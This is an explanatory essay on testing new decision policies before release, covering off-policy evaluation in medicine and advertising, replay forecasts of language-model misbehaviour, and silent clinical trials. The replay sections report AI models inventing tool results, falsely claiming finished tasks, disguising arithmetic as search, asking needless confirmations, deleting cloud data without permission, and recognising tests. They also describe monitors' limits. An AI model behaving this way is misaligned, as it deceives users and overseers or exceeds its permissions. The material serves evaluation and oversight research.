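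For a series of decisions, Jiang and Li apply the formula at each step, working back from the last. They prove that in some settings the variance of their estimate reaches the theoretical minimum for an unbiased method. The variance can still be large, because a good outcome model removes the noise that comes from which decisions the incumbent happened to take, but not the chance differences between patients who get the same treatment.

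### A test that keeps the incumbent by default

The hospital needs more than an estimate to decide whether to switch. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses importance weighting in a test that a candidate policy must pass.

1. The user sets a floor for performance and an acceptable chance of approving a policy that falls below it. In their experiments, the floor was the incumbent's estimated performance and the chance was 5%.
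2. The program puts one fifth of the records aside for searching and keeps four fifths for testing.
3. It searches the smaller part for a single candidate, the one with the best predicted performance among those it expects to pass.
4. From the larger part, it computes a lower bound, a figure that the candidate's true performance should exceed with 95% confidence.
5. If the bound reaches the floor, the program proposes the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the incumbent stays.

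The split matters because a search finds policies that scored well by luck as well as good ones. If the program tested two bad candidates, each with a 5% chance of passing, on the same records, the chance of approving at least one could be as high as 10%. With thousands of candidates, approving a bad one would be hard to avoid.

The hospital counts harm, so it would need an upper bound instead. Suppose 2% of borderline patients come to harm under the incumbent. In 1,000 test records, 200 patients got a review and two of them came to harm, so the estimated harm rate for reviewing everyone is 1%. The upper bound is about 2.2%, which exceeds 2%, so the candidate fails. With 10,000 records and 20 harmed patients among 2,000 reviewed, the estimate is still 1%, but the bound falls to about 1.4% and the candidate passes.

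Those bounds assume that the estimate follows a bell curve, which is doubtful when it depends on two patients. Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of computing a bound. The strictest makes no such assumption but needs the most data. The second, the ordinary t-test, assumes a bell curve. The third, the bootstrap, draws 2,000 new samples from the records to see how much the average varies. In 100,000 trials on skewed data resembling weighted outcomes, the strict bound was never wrong, although a 5% error rate was allowed. The bootstrap was wrong about 5% of the time, as intended, but that rate isn't guaranteed for small samples.

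The strict bound required a moderate amount of data in Mountain Car, a standard toy problem. With it, the program found a safe improvement after 900 simulated runs. It needed only 400 when it searched among policies that mix the incumbent with a new one, which keeps every candidate close to what the records cover.

All these guarantees assume that the process behind the records stays the same. Thomas and colleagues say that they are only approximate otherwise.

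### Repeated tests in online advertising

An organisation can repeat the test whenever new records arrive. Thomas and colleagues call their repeated version Daedalus. It uses the best policy approved so far, adds the results to its records and searches for a further improvement. After 200 runs of Mountain Car, a single test had produced policies scoring about 0.6 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while Daedalus had reached between 0.7 and 0.86. Its newer records came from better policies, so they gave tighter bounds when it tested further improvements.

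They also applied Daedalus to a web page that chooses an advertisement for each visitor, using data from a Fortune 20 company. It found improvements with what they considered a realistic amount of data, and it never approved a policy below the floor. However, they measured performance on 20,000 simulated customer histories, so the result depends partly on a model of customers, and a live test would be stronger evidence.

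Running more rounds also adds risk. The 2015 paper put the chance of approving at least one bad policy at no more than 10%, however many rounds the program ran. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this limit to 5% multiplied by the number of rounds, so after 20 rounds it reaches 100% and offers no protection. To keep the overall risk to 5% across 20 rounds, a company would have to allow only 0.25% in each.

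*Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) describes related work at Adobe with the websites of two banks. One bank chose among seven offers over about 200,000 visits, and the other among 12 offers over 4 million. The banks showed some visitors randomly chosen offers, over about 20,000 visits at the first bank and 250,000 at the second. Adobe's researchers used these visits to validate and test policies they had trained on the other visits. A policy designed to get the next click had the better lower bound on clicks per visit, while one designed for the long run had the better lower bound on clicks per visitor.

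The random visits provided overlap because every offer had a known chance of appearing. The researchers also made their candidate policies pick a random offer 10% of the time, which made them easier to evaluate. Adding more randomness to a candidate makes the estimate more precise, but the policy being evaluated is then worse than the one the bank would like to use.

### Changing only some decisions

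A candidate policy need not replace the incumbent in every case. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) let a policy choose "treat", "do not treat" or "abstain", and the incumbent decides the cases where it abstains.

The program finds the policy with the best estimated value on half of the training records and collects all the policies that did nearly as well. If one of these disagrees with the best policy on a case, there is too little data to choose between them, so that is a case for abstaining. The program uses the other half of the records to choose among the resulting policies, giving each a small bonus for every abstention. A larger bonus makes the chosen policy more cautious.

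The program then uses a separate set of records to test whether the combined policy beats the incumbent. Where the two policies make the same decision, their outcomes cancel and add no noise to the comparison. If the hospital's candidate changed the decision for only 300 of 2,000 borderline patients, only those 300 would affect the test. The program tries several bonuses, starting with the smallest, and divides the permitted 5% risk among them.

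On synthetic data, Sawarni and colleagues compared this method with two versions of the 2015 test and with a simpler method that tests only the policy with the best estimate. In more than 2,000 repetitions, their method approved a worse policy at most 5% of the time. The simpler method did better with 500 records or fewer. With 1,000 or more, their method found improvements most often, and the improvements were larger on average.

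The comparison shows that abstaining makes better use of limited data when the assumptions hold. They held by design in the synthetic data, because every patient had a real chance of either treatment and nothing unrecorded influenced the choice. The method also handles only two options, so it can't yet set a dose.

### Adding synthetic records

Another recent approach adds synthetic cases where the records are sparse. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) fits a generative model to half of the real records and uses it to produce synthetic histories under the candidate policy. It then uses the other half to correct the model's errors, much as the doubly robust estimate does. Finally, it swaps the halves, repeats the procedure and averages the two results.

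They tested this method, called DR-PPI, in three simulators and on MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. In the hospital data, they used the results of patients who had received lower doses of potassium to predict the results of higher doses, then compared the prediction with the results of patients who had received the higher doses. The table gives the width of each 95% interval. A narrower interval is better if it contains the true value.

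| Setting | True value | Weighting real records only | DR-PPI | Synthetic records added without correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated stock control | −428.5 | 1,930 | 1,918 | 55, missed the truth |
| Simulated sepsis care | −0.56 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 0.008, missed the truth |
| Simulated running robot | 1,976 | 272 | 282 | 152, missed the truth |
| Potassium doses in MIMIC-IV | 0.746 | 1.09 | 1.19 | 0.008, missed the truth |

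DR-PPI gave narrower intervals in two of the four settings, and in one of those, stock control, the difference was less than 1%. Mandyam and colleagues explain that synthetic records help little when the generative model is poor or when events follow a nearly fixed course. Over repeated runs, 96% to 98% of the intervals contained the true value, so the method does not understate its uncertainty. But an interval 1.19 wide around a value of 0.746 would seldom be narrow enough to decide whether to change a treatment.

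The more important result is in the last column, where simply adding synthetic records to the real ones gave very narrow intervals that were wrong in every setting. This happened because the calculation treated the synthetic records as real patients.

Mandyam and colleagues also have a method for a single starting point, such as patients at one stage of a disease. On the potassium data, its interval was only 0.13 wide and contained the true value. Over repeated runs in four settings, however, between 92% and 98% of its intervals contained the true value, and the rate was below the intended 95% in three of the settings.

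### Decisions the incumbent never took

Critics of off-policy evaluation object that organisations most want to know about new decisions, which are missing from their records. Nothing in the calculation shows that these decisions are missing. Thomas and colleagues note that the weighted estimate is too low when the candidate policy takes decisions that the incumbent never took. This makes the candidate look worse than it is when the estimate measures a good outcome, such as clicks or survivors, but safer than it is when a hospital is measuring harm.

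Suppose the incumbent policy reviewed every patient with chest pain and the candidate would review none of them. Their records all get a weight of zero, so these patients add nothing to the estimated harm, although they may be the ones who would die under the candidate. Analysts can detect the problem by checking the average weight, which should be close to 1 with full overlap. An average of 0.9 across many records suggests that about a tenth of the candidate's decisions have no counterpart in the records.

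Supporters have two replies. An organisation can restrict the candidate to decisions the incumbent sometimes took and leave the rest unchanged, which is safe but rules out the boldest improvements. It can also add some randomness to its present decisions, as the banks did with their offers. Where specialists are scarce, a lottery among borderline patients may even be the fairest rule, but withholding reviews at random from people with chest pain would be much harder to justify. Because added randomness changes how some people are treated, the claim that nobody new is exposed holds only when the randomness was already there.

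Weighted records can mislead even when overlap is complete. The specialist who reviewed the hospital's 20 patients did not have the other 80 to see. If everyone gets a review, the queue grows and each review comes later. The weighted records don't capture that delay, but a simulation of the hospital's workflow can estimate it.

### Reasons that nobody wrote down

Now suppose that nurses, rather than a lottery, choose which borderline patients see a specialist. Half of the patients look unwell in a way the records do not capture. The nurses send 30% of these patients and 10% of the others, so the overall share is still 20%. Seeing a specialist cuts the risk of harm by a third for everyone, from 3% to 2% for patients who look unwell and from 0.6% to 0.4% for the rest.

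Reviewing everybody would therefore reduce harm from 1.8% to 1.2%. But in the records, three quarters of the reviewed patients had looked unwell. Harm came to 1.6% of all reviewed patients and 1.65% of unreviewed patients, so the reviews look almost useless. Statisticians call this hidden confounding. A million more records would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

The doubly robust estimate does not solve the problem of unrecorded reasons, because both of its models use the same incomplete information. The problem does not arise when a lottery or a computer made the choice, since the organisation then knows exactly what the choice depended on. Off-policy evaluation therefore suits websites better than hospital wards. For human decisions, organisations can record more of the reasons, and analysts can calculate how strong an unrecorded reason would have to be to overturn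 the result.

Even without a hidden reason, analysts who estimate the incumbent's probabilities can get them slightly wrong. In Mandyam and colleagues' stock-control simulator, the incumbent took each of 11 actions with equal probability, about 9%. When they misstated ten of those probabilities by two percentage points, the share of DR-PPI intervals that contained the truth fell from 96% to 82%.

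### How few records count

A large database can shrink to almost nothing once the weights are applied. Analysts measure this with the effective sample size:

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For the hospital's 100 borderline patients, this is 100² / (20 × 5²) = 20, as expected, since only 20 patients had the review in question.

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates learned policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke, gives a far worse example. Its registry covers 129,000 patients. In one analysis of 44,894 patients, the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the records, while the study cites 10% as a common minimum for a reliable estimate. The largest weight was about 980 trillion.

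Analysts often respond by capping the weights. A cap stops one patient from dominating the estimate but introduces bias, because it gives less weight to the patients whose treatment most resembled the candidate's. In the stroke study, the researchers capped weights at 10 and compared a doubly robust estimate with one from a fitted model. The two differed by 0.055, more than the tolerance of 0.02. After the researchers adjusted the outcome measure for known confounding, the gap fell to 0.007. Such agreement is reassuring about the calculation, but two estimates can share a hidden bias.

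### The dispute over sepsis treatment

Doctors treating sepsis repeatedly adjust fluids and blood-pressure drugs, but the most important outcome, survival, is known only at the end. In 2018 Komorowski and colleagues published a paper titled "The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care." Another group of researchers published a paper with the same title rephrased as a question.

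In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman and colleagues examine how to check such a claim. They explain that without useful intermediate outcomes, the analyst needs patients whose whole course of treatment matched the learned policy. If doctors had a 50% chance of agreeing with the policy at each of ten decisions, about one patient in 1,024 would match throughout, or about ten in a database of 10,000.

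The length of a step also matters, and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) studies it. Shorter steps follow a patient's care more closely, but they add decisions, each of which multiplies the weights again.

Gottesman and colleagues used a sepsis case study to illustrate the difficulty. They randomly split their data 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of the patients and evaluating it on the other 20% with four weighting methods, two of them doubly robust. Any hospital could run the same check. If the estimated benefit depends heavily on which patients are in the test set or which method the analyst chooses, the hospital can't conclude from its records that the policy is better.

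Better statistics can only partly make up for the shortage of matching patients. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) points out that even doubly robust estimates depend on the effective sample size. Confounding can also distort the results, because doctors give the strongest drugs to the patients who worry them most. If the records miss some of the doctors' reasons for worry, high doses will appear to cause deaths, and a policy that gives lower doses will appear to save lives.

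Supporters can fairly answer that sepsis is close to the hardest case for this method. The weighted estimate deserves trust when a computer makes one decision per person and records the probabilities of its choices, which is close to the easiest case. For sepsis, past records can suggest which treatment rules are worth testing, but they are too weak to justify using a rule on patients without a trial.

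## The case for replaying real conversations

A hospital can run a new model on last year's patients to see which of them it would have sent to a specialist, but not how those patients would then have fared. Developers of language models can learn more by replaying old requests through an unreleased model, because many failures are visible in the reply itself, such as an invented source or an explanation of how to hurt someone.

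Deployment simulation, the method of Williams and colleagues, replays real conversations. Developers more often test a model on prompts they wrote or chose for their difficulty. Such prompts can show that a model can fail, but they are little help in estimating how often it will fail in ordinary use, because users rarely send anything like them.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps.

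1. The developer draws a random sample of messages that users recently sent to the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest.
2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
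4. The developer adds any new kinds to its list and fixes the instructions for a grader, which is another language model. The share of replies that the grader flags for each kind of misbehaviour is the forecast.
5. After release, the same grader counts the same behaviours in real conversations with the new model, and the developer compares the two rates.

The developer can use the count after release to find out whether its forecast was wrong, which it could not do with a score on a set of test prompts.

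### Why the next reply needs no weights

Importance weights would be useless for whole replies. Two models almost never write the same 200 words, so hardly any recorded reply would be one that the new model was likely to give. Replay avoids the problem because the developer can generate the missing decision and grade it. The forecast rate is a plain average:

forecast = (1/n) × Σ g(hᵢ, aᵢ)

Here hᵢ is a conversation up to the user's message, aᵢ is the new model's reply to it, and g is 1 if the grader finds the misbehaviour in question and 0 if not. Every term is known. However, the forecast doesn't cover what happens after the reply. For example, a grader can see that medical advice is dangerous, but not whether anyone followed it.

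The average is a good forecast only if the old conversations resemble the ones the new model will have. That is a fair assumption for a user's opening message, which is written before any reply, but later messages depend on what the old model said. Suppose someone asks how much of a painkiller to take, the old model asks their age, and they answer that they are 14. The new model might have recommended an adult dose straight away. A replay that starts from the user's second message can miss that mistake, because the user's age is already in the conversation.

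To correct for this, analysts would have to weight every earlier reply and multiply the weights, which creates the same problem as with long treatment records. Williams and colleagues leave the old replies in place and generate only one new reply per conversation. They tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

### Forecasts for the GPT-5 models

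The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, a period that included four GPT-5 series releases. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, coding agents, companies that connect their own software to the model, and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of what people do with these models.

They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern the content of a reply, such as harassment or help with a violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception or evasion, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

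The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 when the results already existed. For GPT-5.4, it set a stricter test by registering its forecasts, hypotheses and scoring rule on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. According to the paper, nobody on the team looked at the results until 21 April. The team therefore made the forecasts in the main analysis without seeing the results, but not entirely before the release.

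Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One uses difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. The other assumes that each behaviour will be as common as it was under the previous model.

Replay was better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Both methods could make predictions for nine content categories over three changes of model. In 13 of these 27 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of the 13 (92%) and the difficult prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremist content, where the prompts predicted no change because no model had failed any of them. The gap was narrower over all 27 cases, with replay right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

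The forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were less consistent. The table shows some of the best and worst, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate under GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing what a tool returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
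| Stating as fact what the model's own reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. It was also well below the rate for GPT-5.2, but the behaviour then tripled. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how much anyone can rely on the current method.

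The team had registered the hypothesis that replay would beat the assumption of no change. The score was the negative log-likelihood,

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies checked and K is the number flagged. A lower score means that the forecast made the observed count less surprising. Replay scored better than the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories but worse on average, so the hypothesis got no support. Errors about common behaviours count heavily in this score. The forecast for untrue statements was only 2.5 times too low, yet it did more damage to the average than the forecast for calculator hacking.

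Replay had the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. This favours replay, because a forecast is most useful when something changes. Before release, though, a developer doesn't know which categories will change that much.

The advantage over difficult prompts also depends on which version of the forecasts one uses. For those registered before release, the lead could be chance, since a lead at least as large would appear about 13% of the time if the two methods were equally good. For the updated forecasts, this figure fell to 0.6%. Williams and colleagues then found a mistake that had made the difficult prompts look worse than they were, and correcting it raised the figure to 4.7%. They say this last result should not count as confirmation, because they had already seen the outcomes when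 they made the correction.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a modest median error across all the forecasts, a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would typically get a forecast of about 7 or 15. It also reports that the largest errors can be roughly ten times larger.

Williams and colleagues could test their audit for new kinds of misbehaviour on only one example, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. They report that auditing a simulated release would have caught it in advance. After GPT-5.4 came out, they audited about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. A behaviour that occurs in 2.9 of every 100,000 replies would appear about 20 times in a sample of that size, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The audit can therefore rule out new behaviours at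 that rate or above, provided it never misses one that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for that assumption is the result for calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

### Where the errors came from

After GPT-5.4's release, the team could replay the model on conversations from its own users as well as on those from GPT-5.2's users. Let F be the forecast rate, R the rate when GPT-5.4 is replayed on its own users' conversations, and A the actual rate. Then

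F / A = (F / R) × (R / A)

The ratio F/R measures the effect of the change in conversations, because the model and the test software are the same in both runs. The ratio R/A measures the effect of the test environment, because the same model answers the same kind of conversation in different surroundings. The two effects can cancel. If F is 30, R is 15 and A is 30, the forecast looks perfect even though each ratio is off by a factor of two.

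The test environment accounted for most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the test replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, and they say they have since fixed this.

This favors the method because engineers can repair their own software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the figure of 2.5 comes from two similar models released about three months apart. Conversations could change far more when a new model can do things the old one could not.

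Rates also drifted while a single model was in service, and in the typical category they varied more during that time than between one model and the next. OpenAI was changing its standing instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain some of the drift. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a long period, and they now think the most recent ones would have given better forecasts.

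### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

If a model recognises a test, it may behave better than it would with real users. To measure this recognition, the team asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from real use or from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) and for reasoning about how people oversee it. The June 2026 version of the paper by Williams and colleagues reports how often each occurred.

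| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests that tempt the model to cheat | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

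Most of the ordinary tests were recognizable by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When GPT-5.2 mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

This is the study's clearest result, but it has limits. GPT-5.2 was replaying conversations with its own users, so the earlier replies were in its style. An unreleased model has to continue a conversation that another model began, and it might detect the difference. The rate could also be low on average but higher in the conversations that matter most for safety.

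In ordinary tests, models still sometimes recognise that they are being tested, a problem that replaying real conversations avoids. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates models for signs of deception, found that an early version of GPT-5.5 mentioned being in an alignment test in 43% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16%. For GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, Forkast reports awareness of testing in 41.1% of samples. A drop in such figures is hard to interpret, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

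### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replay is harder when the model is an agent that edits files and runs commands. A typical session can involve hundreds of actions, and each result depends on files and services that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the results. They took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff had used Codex, the company's coding agent, with GPT-5.4, and let GPT-5.5 continue them. Whenever GPT-5.5 tried to use a tool, the simulating model supplied a response. It could draw on

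- the original session, including any errors and lost connections in it,
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could safely run commands,
- a database of tool calls and responses from other sessions,
- network services that it could read but not change.

To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated continuation of the same session, in random order, and asked it to pick the real one. A perfect simulation would be picked half the time. The simulated continuations were picked 49.5% of the time with all four aids, up from 11.6% without them.

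A continuation can seem real and still be wrong if the simulating model generates a plausible result that the real tool would not have returned. Comparing the simulation's rates of misbehaviour with known rates is a better check. When GPT-5.4 continued sessions it had begun, OpenAI found that the simulated rates agreed with the real ones, but only just within the margin of error. The original session also becomes less useful as the new model's actions diverge from the old model's.

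### What outsiders can check

OpenAI's conversations are private, so an outside auditor can't repeat the study. Williams and colleagues tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to have their conversations published. Each of three GPT-5 models wrote a new final reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

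The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI data. They were right about which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An auditor could use them to find out roughly which failures are common, or to compare models from different companies on the same conversations, but not to verify a developer's stated rate.

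Auditors also lack the models' full written reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when looking for deception. Without it, the average WildChat error for the deception categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than others because its conversations came from ChatGPT, and it has not been shown to work for agents that use tools.

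### Forecasts in later releases

OpenAI now publishes replay forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. In April, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) called the method "still experimental" and warned that its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. It also said the forecasts describe the model alone. Other safeguards block some bad replies, so users should see fewer than forecast.

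For its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI ran both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 on conversations from GPT-5.5's users and compared the two simulations, which cancels out any bias that affects both models equally. OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more forbidden sexual content (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%), about 40% fewer unacceptable replies on mental health, and about 30% fewer false claims to have completed a task. It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It tested many categories without correcting for their number, so one or two of these changes may be noise.

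OpenAI could not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the rates after release, because it had since changed the simulation so much that the two were no longer comparable. This is a serious gap, since the check after release is the method's main advantage over an ordinary test.

The evidence on coding agents is more encouraging. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often do things that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without permission. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model. However, some of the replayed sessions came from staff who were already using a near-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on an older model's conversations. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the simulated continuations passed for real only 42% of the time. A more capable judge may detect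 flaws that GPT-5.4 missed.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was flagged for more severe misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. In all these cases, OpenAI was testing its own models on its own data.

### Rare failures, new uses and imperfect graders

A sample of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

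Developers could oversample risky conversations and correct for it with weights, as engineers do with dangerous miles in a driving simulator. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues instead estimate how likely a model is to misbehave on each of a set of requests, then measure how the highest of these probabilities grows as the set gets larger. They extrapolate from the worst 1% and 0.1% of 1,000 requests to the worst request in 100,000. In one test, their forecasts from 900 requests were generally within a factor of ten of the true risk at 90,000. The method assumes that the trend continues beyond the sample, which may not hold if the rarest failures have a different cause.

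A larger sample does not help with new uses. Old conversations contain few requests for things that the old model could not do, and people may give a better model riskier work. Users also adapt to a model once they have it. Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.

All the rates also depend on the grader. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 2 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader flags both but also wrongly flags another 10. Five out of six flags are then false. Because the same grader measures the rate before and after release, the forecast and the result can agree closely while both are wrong.

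New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to grade. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI reports that its monitor for coding agents caught 97.6% of serious misbehaviour in repeated runs on 21 real transcripts. OpenAI then removed the description of each type of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, to imitate a type nobody had foreseen. The monitor still flagged 95% of the serious cases as at least moderate, but rated fewer than half as serious. Staff mainly review cases rated serious or worse.

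Some deception is visible only in a model's written reasoning, so graders need to be able to understand that reasoning. If it gives no sign that the model knows a statement is false, a grader can't tell a lie from a mistake. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, which means it is harder to infer what the model is doing. Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams, who worked on the deployment simulation study, have publicly expressed deep concern about the decline, according to Forkast.

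## The case for releasing in stages

Simulators, past records and replayed conversations each leave out part of the setting where a policy will be used. Williams and colleagues, for example, could trace their largest forecasting errors only once they had live results for comparison. Supporters of staged rollout conclude that some faults appear only in real use. They recommend trying a candidate policy on a few real cases and adding more only while the results stay acceptable.

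They also argue that delay, like release, can harm people. If the invented hospital's candidate would prevent ten of the 50 missed deteriorations a month, ten patients come to avoidable harm in each extra month of testing. If it would instead cause ten more, a full release harms ten extra patients a month. The hospital can use the candidate for 5% of patients while it finds out which is true, which risks harming about one extra patient every two months.

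Delay can also make the eventual release more dangerous. QCon San Francisco's *The Freeze Paradox* (2026), the abstract of a talk by two Netflix employees, describes what happens when a company halts all software releases after a failure. Bugs go unfixed, security patches are delayed, and a backlog of changes goes live all at once when the halt ends.

### The cost of waiting for safer cars

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how many road deaths a delay in releasing driverless cars could cause. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises their comparison of two policies: letting the public buy the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, or only once they are nearly perfect.

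In outline, the calculation is

lives saved in a year = D × s × e

where D is the number of road deaths there would be without driverless cars, s is the share of miles they drive, and e is the proportion by which they cut deaths per mile. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. With that number of deaths, cars that drove 10% of miles and were 10% safer would save about 370 lives a year. If they drove 80% of miles and were 90% safer, they would save about 26,600. Most of the benefit comes late, so an early launch helps mainly by bringing that period forward.

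The RAND summary gives two scenarios in detail.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average human | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% safer than human drivers | By 2035 | From launch |
| Driverless cars reach 80% of US miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The late launch leads to 520,000 more deaths than the early one, even though buyers adopt the cars faster after a late launch. In all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined, the early launch saved more lives over the long term, and in most it also saved more in the near term. The abstract of their full RAND report makes a slightly weaker claim about the long term, that waiting led at best to about as many deaths as an early launch and at worst to over half a million more.

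These forecasts are conditional. Users supply figures for how fast people will buy the cars and how fast the cars will improve, and the model calculates the deaths. RAND explains that the model does not predict those figures itself. Agreement across 500 scenarios shows that the conclusion holds throughout the range Kalra and Groves chose, but actual events may fall outside that range. Because the scenarios have dates, anyone can compare them with what happened after 2020.

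The argument depends heavily on how the cars improve. Kalra and Groves assume that the software learns from driving on real roads, so wide use speeds up progress. If developers could make the same progress with simulators and a small test fleet, waiting would do less harm.

The argument also assumes the car is known to be 10% safer than a human driver. Kalra pointed out that there was no accepted way to establish this before the cars were in wide use. The estimate therefore supports releasing a car known to be slightly better than a human driver, but not one whose safety is unknown. She also warned that a public backlash after a crash could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths of all, and she thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. RAND discloses that her spouse had co-founded a self-driving vehicle company, and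 states that neither he nor his employers influenced the report.

### Silent trials

An organisation can begin with a silent trial, in which the candidate model runs on each case as it arrives, but nobody sees or acts on its output. The incumbent still makes every decision, so a fault in the candidate does not affect anyone's treatment.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of this kind at a children's hospital in Toronto. The model uses ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney that occurs when urine does not drain properly, to predict which kidneys will need surgery. Good predictions could bring surgery forward for the infants who need it and spare the others painful tests.

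The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that the model ranks a random kidney that needed surgery above a random one that did not. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.90 on images held back from the original data, but 0.50 on 523 kidneys scanned between August and December 2020. At the threshold the team had set, the model flagged every kidney.

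The team suspected three causes: the new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average instead of 61; more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side; and the images looked different, even after the same cropping and processing. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main problem was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs before the model read them, the AUC rose to 0.85.

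The team then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where the AUC was 0.91. The 0.91 is stronger evidence than the 0.85, because the team had found its repair by experimenting on the first trial's data. A model with a high AUC can still raise many false alarms. In the second trial, the model caught 97% of the 75 kidneys that needed surgery but also flagged 46% of the 636 that did not, so only about one flag in five was correct.

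Tests on the original records could not have revealed the fault, because all the original images were in the old format. Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, list other problems that silent trials can uncover. A model may need a test result that appears in old records but arrives too late for the live decision. The hospital's software may fail to find eligible patients, or predictions may come back after doctors have already acted. Campanella and colleagues' software, which runs silent trials of models that read tissue slides, logs each case so that a hospital can count such failures.

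Silence also makes accuracy easier to interpret, because predictions that nobody acts on can't change the outcomes.

### What silent trials leave out

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, a study led from Adelaide University, covers trials published from 2015 to 2025. Its researchers found 891 articles and selected 75. The review reports that the overwhelming majority measured AUC and similar technical quantities. Far fewer checked the model's output against the patients' actual clinical condition, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The articles also included relatively little about how staff would use the tools or what the people affected thought of them.

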